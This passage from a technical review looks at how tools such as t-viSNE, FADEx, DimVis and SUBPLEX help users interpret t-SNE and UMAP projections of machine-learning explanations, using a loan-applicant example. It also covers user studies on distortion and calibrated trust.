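Correcting the distances from one point can make other distances worse. MDS arranges the four equally different applicants in a square with sides of 60 points and diagonals of 85, although every distance should be 71. Suppose the officer chooses the applicant with a low income, and the tool moves the other three straight towards or away from that person until each is 71 points away. The two who started at the corners next to the chosen applicant are now 100 points from each other, up from 85, and each is 54 points from the fourth applicant, down from 60. The corrected picture shows the chosen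 applicant's distances accurately but makes the distances among the other three less accurate, so the officer should treat it as a temporary view.

*Probing Projections* (Stahnke and Dörk, 2016) describes a tool that lets users compare points and see how individual features influence the layout. In the paper's evaluation, data analysts used the tool to explore several datasets.

### What t-SNE normally discards

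Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) built t-viSNE, a tool that displays information t-SNE calculates but does not draw. By default, a point's colour shows the density of its neighbourhood in the original data, and its size shows the error remaining for that point after t-SNE's optimization. A separate chart shows how well the plot preserves neighbourhoods.

The tool colours each point by its density, calculated as 1/σ², where σ is the width that t-SNE sets for the point's neighbourhood. Points in crowded neighbourhoods therefore get high values. In the earlier example of two groups of applicants, contributions differ by about 2 points in the first group and about 20 in the second. The second group's σ is ten times as large, so its density value is a hundredth of the first group's. When Chatzimparmpas and colleagues plotted the medical records of 768 women, some with diabetes, one of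 the most compact clusters in the plot was sparse in the original data.

A point's remaining cost is the part of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that t-SNE could not remove for that point. Where point size shows this cost, a large point indicates a poor fit. But false neighbours add almost nothing to the divergence, so a small point may still have the wrong points around it.

Neighbourhood preservation covers both kinds of error. The chart shows the average overlap between a point's original neighbours and its neighbours in the plot, for neighbourhoods of different sizes. Users can draw a loop around some points to compare them with the whole plot. In the diabetes data, one small area had both high remaining cost and poor preservation, and the researchers concluded that they should not trust that area.

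t-viSNE may also encourage a bad habit. Before the analysis starts, it runs t-SNE with 500 combinations of settings and offers the user 25 varied results with their quality scores. The user then picks whichever looks most promising, which may be the one that exaggerates clusters most. The tool also does not address the clusters that t-SNE can produce from random data. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

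### The t-viSNE user study

The researchers compared their tool with Google's Embedding Projector, a widely known program for exploring projections. They recruited 28 volunteers, mostly researchers, and assigned 14 to each tool, balancing the two groups by education and experience. Everyone watched a tutorial, tried the tool freely and then answered questions about a t-SNE plot of 699 breast cancer cases.

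In the most informative question, users judged which of two clusters was denser in the original data. The benign cases were denser, although they could look sparser in the plot. Most t-viSNE users answered correctly because the tool displayed the information lost in the projection, while most Embedding Projector users were misled by a plain t-SNE plot and chose the other cluster.

Most t-viSNE users also recognised that some tiny clumps consisted of identical cases. Six people using the Embedding Projector said they did not know what the clumps were, compared with two using t-viSNE. The two groups took about the same time overall, and most people in each group saw two clusters.

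Participants then rated their tool on a seven-point scale. t-viSNE scored higher in all four categories. The largest difference was in confidence, where it averaged 6.03 against 4.20.

The comparison favoured t-viSNE because the researchers built both the tool and the tasks around the same list of known problems with t-SNE. The density question partly tested whether people could read a colour legend that only the t-viSNE group had. This is a fair test of whether the legend helps, but it does not show that t-viSNE users would notice a problem the tool does not display. The researchers also did not deliberately vary the quality of the plot, so the confidence scores cannot show whether people would have been less confident about a worse one.

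### The uncertainty landscape

Researchers designed the uncertainty landscape for people with no training in machine learning. It came from a project at a natural history research institution whose departments rarely shared knowledge. The researchers wanted to plot the institution's projects by topic so that staff could find colleagues with related work.

In *Towards Supporting Interpretability of Clustering Results with Uncertainty Visualization*, Kinkeldey, Korjakow and Benjamin (2019) argue that distorted positions make clusters hard to interpret and may lead people to distrust the system. They accept that tools like ProxiViz help find outliers and clusters, but suspect that displaying distortions is too technical for non-experts. They instead leave the positions unexplained and show how well each project fits its cluster.

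The software turns each project's abstract into a vector of topics and groups the vectors with K-means. It then uses t-SNE or a similar method to give every project a position on the page, and shifts the projects onto a regular grid. The grid loses the exact positions but prevents overlap, which leaves room for a shaded relief in the background. The height of the relief shows how well each project fits its cluster, with hills where the project's vector is close to the cluster's centre and basins where the vector is far from it.

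In one example, two projects in a basin shared most of their topics with each other but no main topic with their cluster. Someone who knew the subject could judge whether their topics were related to the cluster's main topics or the projects were real outliers.

The landscape's heights come from the full topic vectors, so the projection cannot distort them. But they measure uncertainty about the clusters, not errors in the layout. A project on a hilltop can still have false neighbours, an error that CheckViz would flag.

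Equal heights can also mislead. Suppose one applicant lost 20 more points for missed payments than the centre of a cluster, another lost 20 fewer, and both matched the centre otherwise. They would appear at the same height despite being 40 points apart. Kinkeldey and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the software interpolates the slopes between projects with no evidence about what lies there.

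The 2019 paper predicts that the landscape will increase trust, meaning trust that develops as people use a system. The definition it cites covers both how accurate people's conclusions are and how accurate people think they are. One can rise while the other falls, so a study would need to measure them separately. The paper presents a prototype and measures neither.

### How the institution's staff read it

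The researchers had predicted distrust, but when they showed staff the first version of the plot, without the landscape, people took it as a picture of how things really were. It showed only possible similarities computed by one algorithm.

In *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization*, Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021) therefore ran a three-hour workshop with six of the institution's staff, who worked in areas such as research, exhibition design and science communication. The participants formed three pairs, and a researcher observed each one.

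The researchers used paper materials so that participants would not focus on buttons and menus. Each pair received a card showing 81 projects on a grid, a book of project summaries, and four transparent sheets to lay over the card. One sheet listed keywords for each project, another listed keywords for each cluster, a third showed the clusters as coloured regions, and the fourth showed the uncertainty landscape.

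The pairs used the sheets in six open-ended tasks and then decided where two new projects belonged. After a break, they used materials such as clay and string to build models of research at their institution. Finally, they swapped models and placed two more projects in another pair's model. Three researchers analysed over nine hours of recordings.

The landscape prompted participants to think about the algorithm in a way the other sheets did not, although it was not the sheet they used most. One participant said of an area, "Here [the algorithm] is not so sure", and described trenches between clusters where "the machine doesn't know where to go". Another noticed that the landscape marked a project as uncertain even though its keywords matched those of its cluster.

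Participants used the keyword sheets mainly to complete the tasks. They used the coloured regions to look for hierarchies that the algorithm had not calculated, such as one cluster for research and another for its results. One participant objected that "zoology" should not appear in two clusters. Zoology was a department at this institution, but the software treated the name as just another word.

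Two of the three pairs read the landscape in a way its designers had not intended. They thought the light areas, which marked a good fit, contained exemplary projects that dominated their clusters. One participant said, "This light project is significant for the cluster, the rest follows". One pair then made this idea central to their reading of the plot.

The interpretation was partly right, because a project close to the centre of its cluster is a typical member. SUBPLEX marks the most central applicant in each cluster for much the same reason. But being typical does not make a project important, and the other projects do not follow it. The lender's staff could make the same mistake by assuming that the most central applicant set the pattern for how the model treated the rest of the group.

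Benjamin and colleagues see the unexpected reading as productive because it led people to compare the sheets and question whether they agreed. That is plausible for a tool meant to start conversations between departments, but less reassuring for one that supports loan decisions, where a useful discussion can still end in the wrong conclusion.

The workshop shows that non-experts can use such a display to question an algorithm but may also misread it. It had six volunteers from one institution, so it cannot show how common either reaction is. The researchers did not measure trust, score the participants' conclusions or compare the participants with people who worked without the landscape.

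### More trust or better judgement?

A successful design should produce calibrated trust, meaning that readers believe the faithful regions of a plot and doubt the distorted ones. An overall measure of trust can miss this completely, and the invented figures below show why. In this example, readers judge 50 true statements about a plot's faithful regions and 50 false statements about its distorted regions.

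| Design | True statements believed | False statements believed | Total believed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plot | 35 | 35 | 70 | 50 |
| More attractive plot | 45 | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| Plot with warnings everywhere | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Plot with warnings in the right places | 45 | 10 | 55 | 85 |

Readers trust the attractive plot most, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgement. They trust the last plot less than the plain one, but are right far more often when they use it.

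Studies of trust in charts often collect only evidence of how trustworthy charts seem, which cannot distinguish between these designs. For *Trustworthy by Design*, McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025) asked 40 people in the United States to rank charts from news outlets, scientific publications, government bodies and infographics by how trustworthy they seemed. Participants ranked six charts in each of five rounds and later explained their choices. The method shows what makes a chart look trustworthy, but it does not test whether people understood the data.

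McKinley and colleagues distinguish a chart's trustworthiness from a viewer's perception of it. But the definition of trustworthiness they adopt includes any property of a chart that leads users to trust it. By that standard, better graphic design could make a misleading chart more trustworthy.

McKinley and colleagues describe earlier work in which people gave higher trust ratings to colourful charts with decorative elements. Viewers may associate an attractive design with professionalism even when the decoration makes the chart no clearer or more accurate. The 40 participants also disagreed about which features mattered and why, although each person tended to apply the same reasoning from chart to chart. An average rating could therefore stay the same while some people came to trust a design more and others less.

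Error displays add colour and detail to a plot, so they could raise trust for the same superficial reasons. t-viSNE's high confidence scores are therefore hard to interpret, but its users' correct answers about density are evidence that they read the plot better. Even if the institution's staff had said they trusted the plot more with the landscape, the reason might only have been that the shaded hills looked more professional.

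## Can positions be tied back to features, and can users take control?

Software can describe which features lie behind a position or cluster, and it can let users choose the methods that make the plot. These capabilities address two complaints from the SUBPLEX interviews, that the space seemed abstract and that nobody could see where the numbers came from, but neither guarantees that the plot is right. Developers have mostly tested such tools with calculations and case studies on ordinary data, so there is little evidence that they help people judge projections of explanations.

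### Axis lines for nonlinear plots

t-SNE and UMAP plots have no meaningful axes, but it is possible to draw curved lines that do a similar job. Faust, Glickenstein and Scheidegger did this in *DimReader* (2019).

The user picks a feature. For each point, the software calculates which way the point would move on the page, and how far, if that feature increased by a tiny amount. It gets this from the derivatives of the projection algorithm. The result is an arrow vᵢ at every point i. The software then looks for a smooth function f that gives every place on the page a number, such that

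∇f · vᵢ ≈ 1

When a one-unit increase in the feature moves a point, f should rise by one unit between the point's old and new positions. Neighbouring arrows can conflict, so f usually matches them only approximately. Finally, the software draws the contour lines of f, like lines of equal height on a map.

On an ordinary scatterplot, these would be straight, evenly spaced grid lines. On the lender's plot, they might bend and bunch together. Suppose one extra point in the contribution of missed payments moves applicants 2 millimetres to the right in one region and half a millimetre in another. Lines marking steps of 10 points would be 20 millimetres apart in the first region and 5 in the second. The loan officer could see that the same distance on the page represents a larger change in contribution where the lines are closer together.

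The lines are less helpful in the gaps between clusters, where there are no points and the software has to fill in values from the edges. Each feature also needs its own set of lines, so SUBPLEX's credit data would need 37 sets. Faust and colleagues demonstrated the method on synthetic and real datasets. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as slow, limited in the projection methods it supports, and lacking a measure of distortion.

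### Describing a cluster with a second model

Users often want to know what the points in a cluster have in common. *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2021) introduced ClusterShapley, which uses Shapley values, also used to explain predictions, to answer this question.

The user draws loops around clusters in the plot, or lets an algorithm find them. The software labels the original data by cluster and calculates each cluster's centre in the original space. It then measures each point's distance to every centre and divides these distances by their sum. Suppose one cluster consists of Ana and Ben and another is centred on Carla. Ana is about 5 points from the first centre and 118 from the second, so her values are 0.04 and 0.96. Marcílio-Jr and Eler call these values probabilities, but a low value means a good match. An approximate version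 of SHAP then estimates how much each feature contributes to these values. A negative contribution means that the feature makes the point a better match for the cluster.

The calculation uses the plot only to decide which cluster each person belongs to. It can show that missed payments bring Ana close to the centre of her group, but not why t-SNE placed the group where it did. Marcílio-Jr and Eler support the method with case studies of medical and social data.

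Each time the user draws a loop around points in a UMAP plot, DimVis trains a new explainable boosting machine to tell the selected points from all the others. This type of model adds up the separate effects of single features and pairs of features. DimVis ranks the features by their importance to the model and charts the effect of each. It also displays precision, the share of points the model classifies as selected that actually are, and recall, the share of selected points that the model classifies correctly.

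*DimVis* (Salmanian, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the tool on 699 breast cancer cases, then describes a hypothetical doctor, Sara, using it on the records of 768 women, a dataset also used in the t-viSNE paper. Sara doubts that UMAP plots are reliable. She selects one half of a divided cluster, and the model separates it from the rest with a precision and recall of 1.00. She concludes that low insulin is common to the whole cluster and that skin thickness divides it. Salmanian and colleagues plan to test the tool with users but have not yet done so.

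Sara's conclusion is doubtful for a reason unrelated to UMAP. Many zeros in this dataset, including those for insulin and skin thickness, stand for missing measurements. The lowest bars in both of her charts start at zero, so the two halves of the cluster probably differ in which tests the women had, not in their physiology. Only someone who knows the data would notice this from the charts.

### Explaining a cluster that does not exist

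The second model can score perfectly on a cluster that isn't real because, as with the cancer subpopulations, it can learn a boundary that the projection created. Suppose the contributions of missed payments were spread evenly from −100 to 0 points, and the projection opened a false gap at −50. A model trained to recognise the group on one side would learn the rule "below −50" and score 1.00 on both precision and recall. It would score the same if there were no gap and the user had drawn a loop around half of a continuous cloud.

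A histogram of the contributions would reveal the problem, because it would show as many applicants at −50 as anywhere else. The user could also select an arbitrary piece of the same cloud. If the tool describes that piece equally well, a good description is not evidence of a separate group. Testing the model on unseen points would not reveal the problem, because their labels would come from the same misleading plot.

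A low score is more informative. If a flexible model cannot distinguish the selected points using the original features, the projection may have brought together points that have little in common.

No study has measured whether such descriptions make invented clusters more convincing, but the risk is plausible. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often accepted charts of feature contributions that made no sense. Similarly, Sara doubts the projection at the start of her story but explains what its clusters mean by the end, without having checked for distortion.

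### Moving one group onto another

Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, make more use of the projection. They look for a single change to the features that would make the projection place one group where another is now.

The obvious candidate is the difference between the two groups' averages, but that usually involves every feature. The researchers therefore search for a change δ that minimises

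‖r(x̄_A + δ) − r̄_B‖² + λ‖δ‖₁

Here r is the function that turns original data into positions, x̄_A is the average of group A in the original data, and r̄_B is the average position of group B on the page. The first term measures how far A's changed average lands from r̄_B. The second adds up the sizes of the changes, which favors leaving most features unchanged, and λ sets how strongly. Going from A to B and then to C must also equal going straight from A to C.

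Changing Ana's attribution vector into Carla's takes four adjustments: −50 for income, −30 for debt, +100 for missed payments and −20 for credit history. Making only the income and missed payments adjustments would reduce her distance from Carla from 118 points to 36. If the projection then placed her in Carla's group, those two adjustments would be enough to explain the difference in position. This explanation would describe the plot, but Ana couldn't use it as advice on changing her score.

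Plumb and colleagues scored each change on two measures. Correctness is the share of group A that lands on group B, and coverage is the share of group B that the moved points reach. They compared their method with the difference in averages on three small standard datasets and one of gene activity in cells, keeping only the largest adjustments from each method. Their method did at least as well and usually better. On the cell data, it could move one cell type onto another by changing 250 genes, while using the 250 largest differences in averages mostly missed the target.

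They also tested whether the explanations matched the data. In one synthetic dataset, two features determined four groups, and a third feature was almost a copy of one of those two. The difference in averages included the near-copy, but their method left it out. When they added an artificial group to real datasets, the method identified the change they had made, even after they retrained the projection.

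Leaving out the copy was right in that test because the researchers knew which feature had produced the groups. With real data, a short explanation may drop either of two overlapping features, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the dropped feature does not differ between the groups.

The method also needs a differentiable projection, one that can place new points and whose output changes smoothly with its input. Standard t-SNE only arranges the points it is given, so the researchers used a neural network that learns a similar layout. They acknowledge that the network may learn a layout that doesn't match the real structure of the data. A change could then move one group perfectly onto another and still explain a false division.

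### Features and distortion together

FADEx is a more recent attempt to explain positions, and it also measures distortion. It needs only the original data and the finished plot, so it works with any projection method.

For each point, FADEx finds the nearest neighbours in the original data and their positions in the plot. It then fits a linear map, J, from differences in features to differences in position, giving closer neighbours more weight. Each column of J is an arrow showing which way the point would move if one feature increased.

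To rank the features, FADEx splits J into two perpendicular directions in the original data, v₁ and v₂, and the amounts by which J stretches them, λ₁ and λ₂, with λ₁ the larger. The importance of feature j is

φⱼ = |v₁ⱼxⱼ| + (λ₂/λ₁)|v₂ⱼxⱼ|

where xⱼ is the point's value for that feature. The larger stretch, λ₁, doubles as the measure of distortion. A value above 1 means that the plot has spread the neighbourhood out, and a value below 1 means that it has squeezed it.

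Meneses and colleagues tested the rankings on synthetic data with three clusters, each defined by four of twelve features, and recovered the right features for each cluster. They also used images of digits, each with 64 features. When they removed the 15 features that FADEx ranked highest for images of zero, the cluster of zeros broke up in the UMAP plot and mixed with another digit in the t-SNE plot. Removing ClusterShapley's top 15 had a similar effect, which is some evidence for that method too. Removing features chosen by a third method had much less effect on the UMAP plot, so the damage was not simply the result of deleting 15 features.

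The distortion measure was less consistent. Across seven datasets, its correlation with a simpler measure ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 for t-SNE and from 0.56 to 0.92 for UMAP. The simpler measure is the average distance to neighbours in the plot divided by the average distance in the data. Whether a neighbourhood falls above or below the cut-off of 1 also depends on the plot's size, because enlarging a plot stretches every neighbourhood. Comparing regions within one plot is therefore safer than relying on the cut-off.

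In the most persuasive example, a t-SNE plot of a neural network's activations for photographs of cats and dogs contained small groups that mixed the two animals. FADEx traced these groups to features that responded to wire fences and grids, and anyone could see the fences in the photographs. Meneses and colleagues report no user study.

FADEx assumes that positions change smoothly from one neighbour to the next. This is least likely to hold at the edge of a gap, where readers most want an explanation. FADEx generally gave good results with neighbourhoods of about a tenth of the data, but with ten thousand applicants, a neighbourhood that size would contain about a thousand people and could easily span several clusters.

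### Explaining an explanation

All of these methods could be applied to attribution vectors, but the tests described here used other kinds of data. A loan officer who used one this way would be relying on SHAP, the projection, and the method that explains the projection, and each can be wrong. If each step were right for 90 percent of applicants and the errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 73 percent.

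The last explanation can also go wrong in ways specific to attributions. Because FADEx multiplies by xⱼ, a contribution of zero always gets an importance of zero. When the lender compares Carla with the average approved applicant, her missed payments contribute 0 points. FADEx, working on the unscaled contributions, would therefore rate missed payments as irrelevant to her position, although they separate her from Ana more than any other feature does. If the baseline is the average applicant instead, the contribution is +25 and the importance need not be zero. Yet changing the baseline does not move any of the points in a Euclidean plot of the lender's data.

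The phrase "the contribution of missed payments" is also ambiguous, because it could mean their effect on the score or on the position. If missed payments lowered every applicant's score by 75 points, they would have a large effect on the scores but none on the layout.

Many questions can be answered without a method like FADEx. Attribution vectors already list contributions in common units, so a user who wants to know what a cluster means can compare its average contributions with those of other clusters. Such a method becomes useful when the question is about the layout itself, such as why Carla appears next to Ana.

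### What SUBPLEX's developers changed

SUBPLEX began as a web application. The data scientists working with Chan and colleagues asked for a notebook widget, because they built their models in notebooks and did not want to save and upload files to use a separate program. In the widget, one command returns the selected applicants as a table and another returns the averages for each group. Users can also give the widget a list of applicants to highlight in the plot.

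The developers took longer to make the processing visible. They first added text naming each step, such as "running clustering". After a few interviews, they realised that users also wanted to know which algorithms the tool used and with what parameters. The latest version lets data scientists supply their own preconfigured clustering or dimensionality reduction method.

This most helps people who know which method they want. A data scientist who supplies UMAP with chosen settings knows how the tool made the plot, but someone who accepts the defaults still has to find out. Naming the method may not be enough either, because users could not tell from the label "LAMP" that SUBPLEX shrinks distances within clusters by 30 percent. To answer the participant who wanted to see where the numbers came from, a tool would have to disclose such adjustments and let users turn them off.

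Chan and colleagues do not report a second round of interviews to find out whether the changes affected users' trust. More control could make trust less well calibrated by making cherry-picking easier.

### Teaching people to read projections

Control is more useful to people who understand what they are choosing. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* teaches readers about these choices by letting them apply several projection methods to the same data and adjust the settings. It recommends that they decide what they are looking for before interpreting a plot, because a method can favour distances, neighbours or the original features but cannot preserve all of them.

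Among n points there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, but a flat plot can set only 2n − 3 of them independently, because each point has two coordinates and three of the resulting 2n numbers only shift or rotate the whole picture. For four applicants, a plot can set five of the six distances. For ten thousand applicants, it can set 19,997 of almost 50 million.

The article also offers a simple way to connect positions to features. The method divides the page into cells, one around each point, and colours each cell by the point's value for one feature. Repeating this for every feature produces a row of small maps. If the colours for missed payments changed steadily from left to right, the loan officer could read that direction as roughly "missed payments". If the colours were scattered, no direction would have that meaning. The maps show actual values and need no second model, but the reader has to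 look at one map per feature.

The article does not test whether readers interpret plots better afterwards. In *Navigating High-Dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a guide that lets practitioners assess their own expertise and find papers to read next. They validated it by interviewing three experts, which cannot show whether it helps novices. In the later study of misuse, two of the eight specialists said that even survey papers were hard for novices to understand, and Jeon and colleagues now also recommend workshops and tutorials.

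### Letting software choose the projection

The alternative is to make the choice for people, which Jeon and colleagues recommended "cautiously but strongly" in the 2025 version of their paper on misuse. They imagined a software library, VoyagerDR, that would take a dataset and a task and return the best technique and settings. They argued that this was feasible, partly because *Dataset-Adaptive Dimensionality Reduction for Reliable and Efficient Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) had already used measures of a dataset's complexity to guide such choices.

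Even then, they worried that users would rely on the library and learn little, and suggested it explain its decisions by default. In the 2026 version, Jeon and colleagues give this worry much more weight. They drop VoyagerDR and propose automating repetitive work, such as tuning, while people keep the final decision. They argue that analysts who never configure a projection will be worse at spotting a bad one, and that the aim is to understand the data by comparing several projections, not to find the best one. They envision assistants that estimate how much a user knows and warn about unsuitable settings, but say the right balance between automation and control is still unknown.

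For immediate use, they suggest a workflow:

1. Identify the task.
2. Choose a technique and a quality metric that suit it.
3. Tune the settings to improve the metric.
4. Check where the resulting plot is still distorted.

An analyst who chooses the metric first cannot simply keep the plot with the widest gaps. But the quality of the result still depends on the metric. For example, tuning t-SNE for the trustworthiness metric could still produce false gaps, which that metric barely penalizes. Full automation has the same weakness, and it adds another hidden step for users who already distrust numbers of unknown origin.

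### Grids, trees and graphs

Explanation tools can also arrange items without projection. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested three layouts with 33 staff at an American national laboratory. The participants identified leaves with help from a classifier that was right 71 percent of the time. For each leaf, they saw the classifier's suggestion, decided whether to follow it, and then learned whether it was correct.

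The explanations consisted of similar leaves from the training data. A grid sorted them into columns by species, a tree linked the new leaf to increasingly different ones, and a graph showed all the links between close neighbours. Each leaf appeared as a photograph or a rose chart, a circular chart of its measured features. In a control condition, participants saw no examples.

The researchers defined appropriate trust as following correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones. This measure comes close to testing calibrated trust directly, because a participant who followed every suggestion would have been right in only 20 of the 27 main trials in each condition.

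All the explanations increased appropriate trust compared with the control condition. With photographs, the grid, tree and graph layouts led to equally good decisions, although participants tended to find the grid the most helpful and the graph the least. With rose charts, the tree and graph led to better decisions than the grid. Photographs were much better than rose charts, and this choice mattered far more than the layout.

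The study did not use projections, and its explanations were examples instead of feature contributions. It still suggests that position matters less when people can see whether two items are alike. People cannot compare applicants by looking at photographs, and an attribution vector is more like a rose chart, so layout may matter more in a plot of explanations. Ratings may also mislead designers, since the layout participants liked best for photographs did not improve their decisions.

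### Adding a third dimension

A three-dimensional plot can place four equally different applicants at the corners of a triangular pyramid, which removes the distortion that MDS could not avoid on a flat page. Five such applicants still do not fit, and for ten thousand applicants the plot can set only 29,994 of the 50 million distances.

A screen also shows a three-dimensional plot from only one angle at a time, so points far apart in depth can look like neighbours until the user rotates the plot. In 2013, Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory compared flat and interactive three-dimensional scatterplots of the same data. They found that flat plots were often good enough for seeing whether known classes were separate, and that the third dimension rarely helped. When a flat plot failed, trying another two-dimensional projection method was usually better than adding a third dimension.

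### Using plain charts of the features

The simplest option for users who distrust a projection is to leave it out and plot the feature contributions directly. One strip of points per feature shows every value on a labelled axis, without distortion. However, the amount to read grows quickly with the number of features.

| Display | Items to read with 4 features | Items to read with 37 features |
|---|---|---|
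| One strip per feature | 4 strips | 37 strips |
| Average contributions in five clusters | 20 bars | 185 bars |
| A scatterplot for every pair of features | 6 plots | 666 plots |

Participants in the SUBPLEX interviews found it hard to remember and analyse so many features at once. Separate strips also don't show how features combine. Two clumps in the strip for income and two in the strip for missed payments could come from two groups of applicants or from four. Software can link the strips, so that selecting people in one highlights them in the others, but the user needs some idea of whom to select, which a projection provides.

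Showing only the most important features gives users less to read, but they again need to know how the tool ranked those features. This approach works best when a few features dominate. In the kidney-disease study, the axes of the PCA plot mostly followed the contributions of creatinine and urine protein. A scatterplot of those two contributions would have shown much the same pattern, with axes a doctor could name.

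Such a scatterplot is also a kind of projection. It ignores every other feature, so it can create false neighbours, but the reader knows exactly which features it leaves out. For the lender, a plot of just income and missed payments would put Ana 8 points from Ben and 112 from Carla, close to the true distances of 10 and 118.
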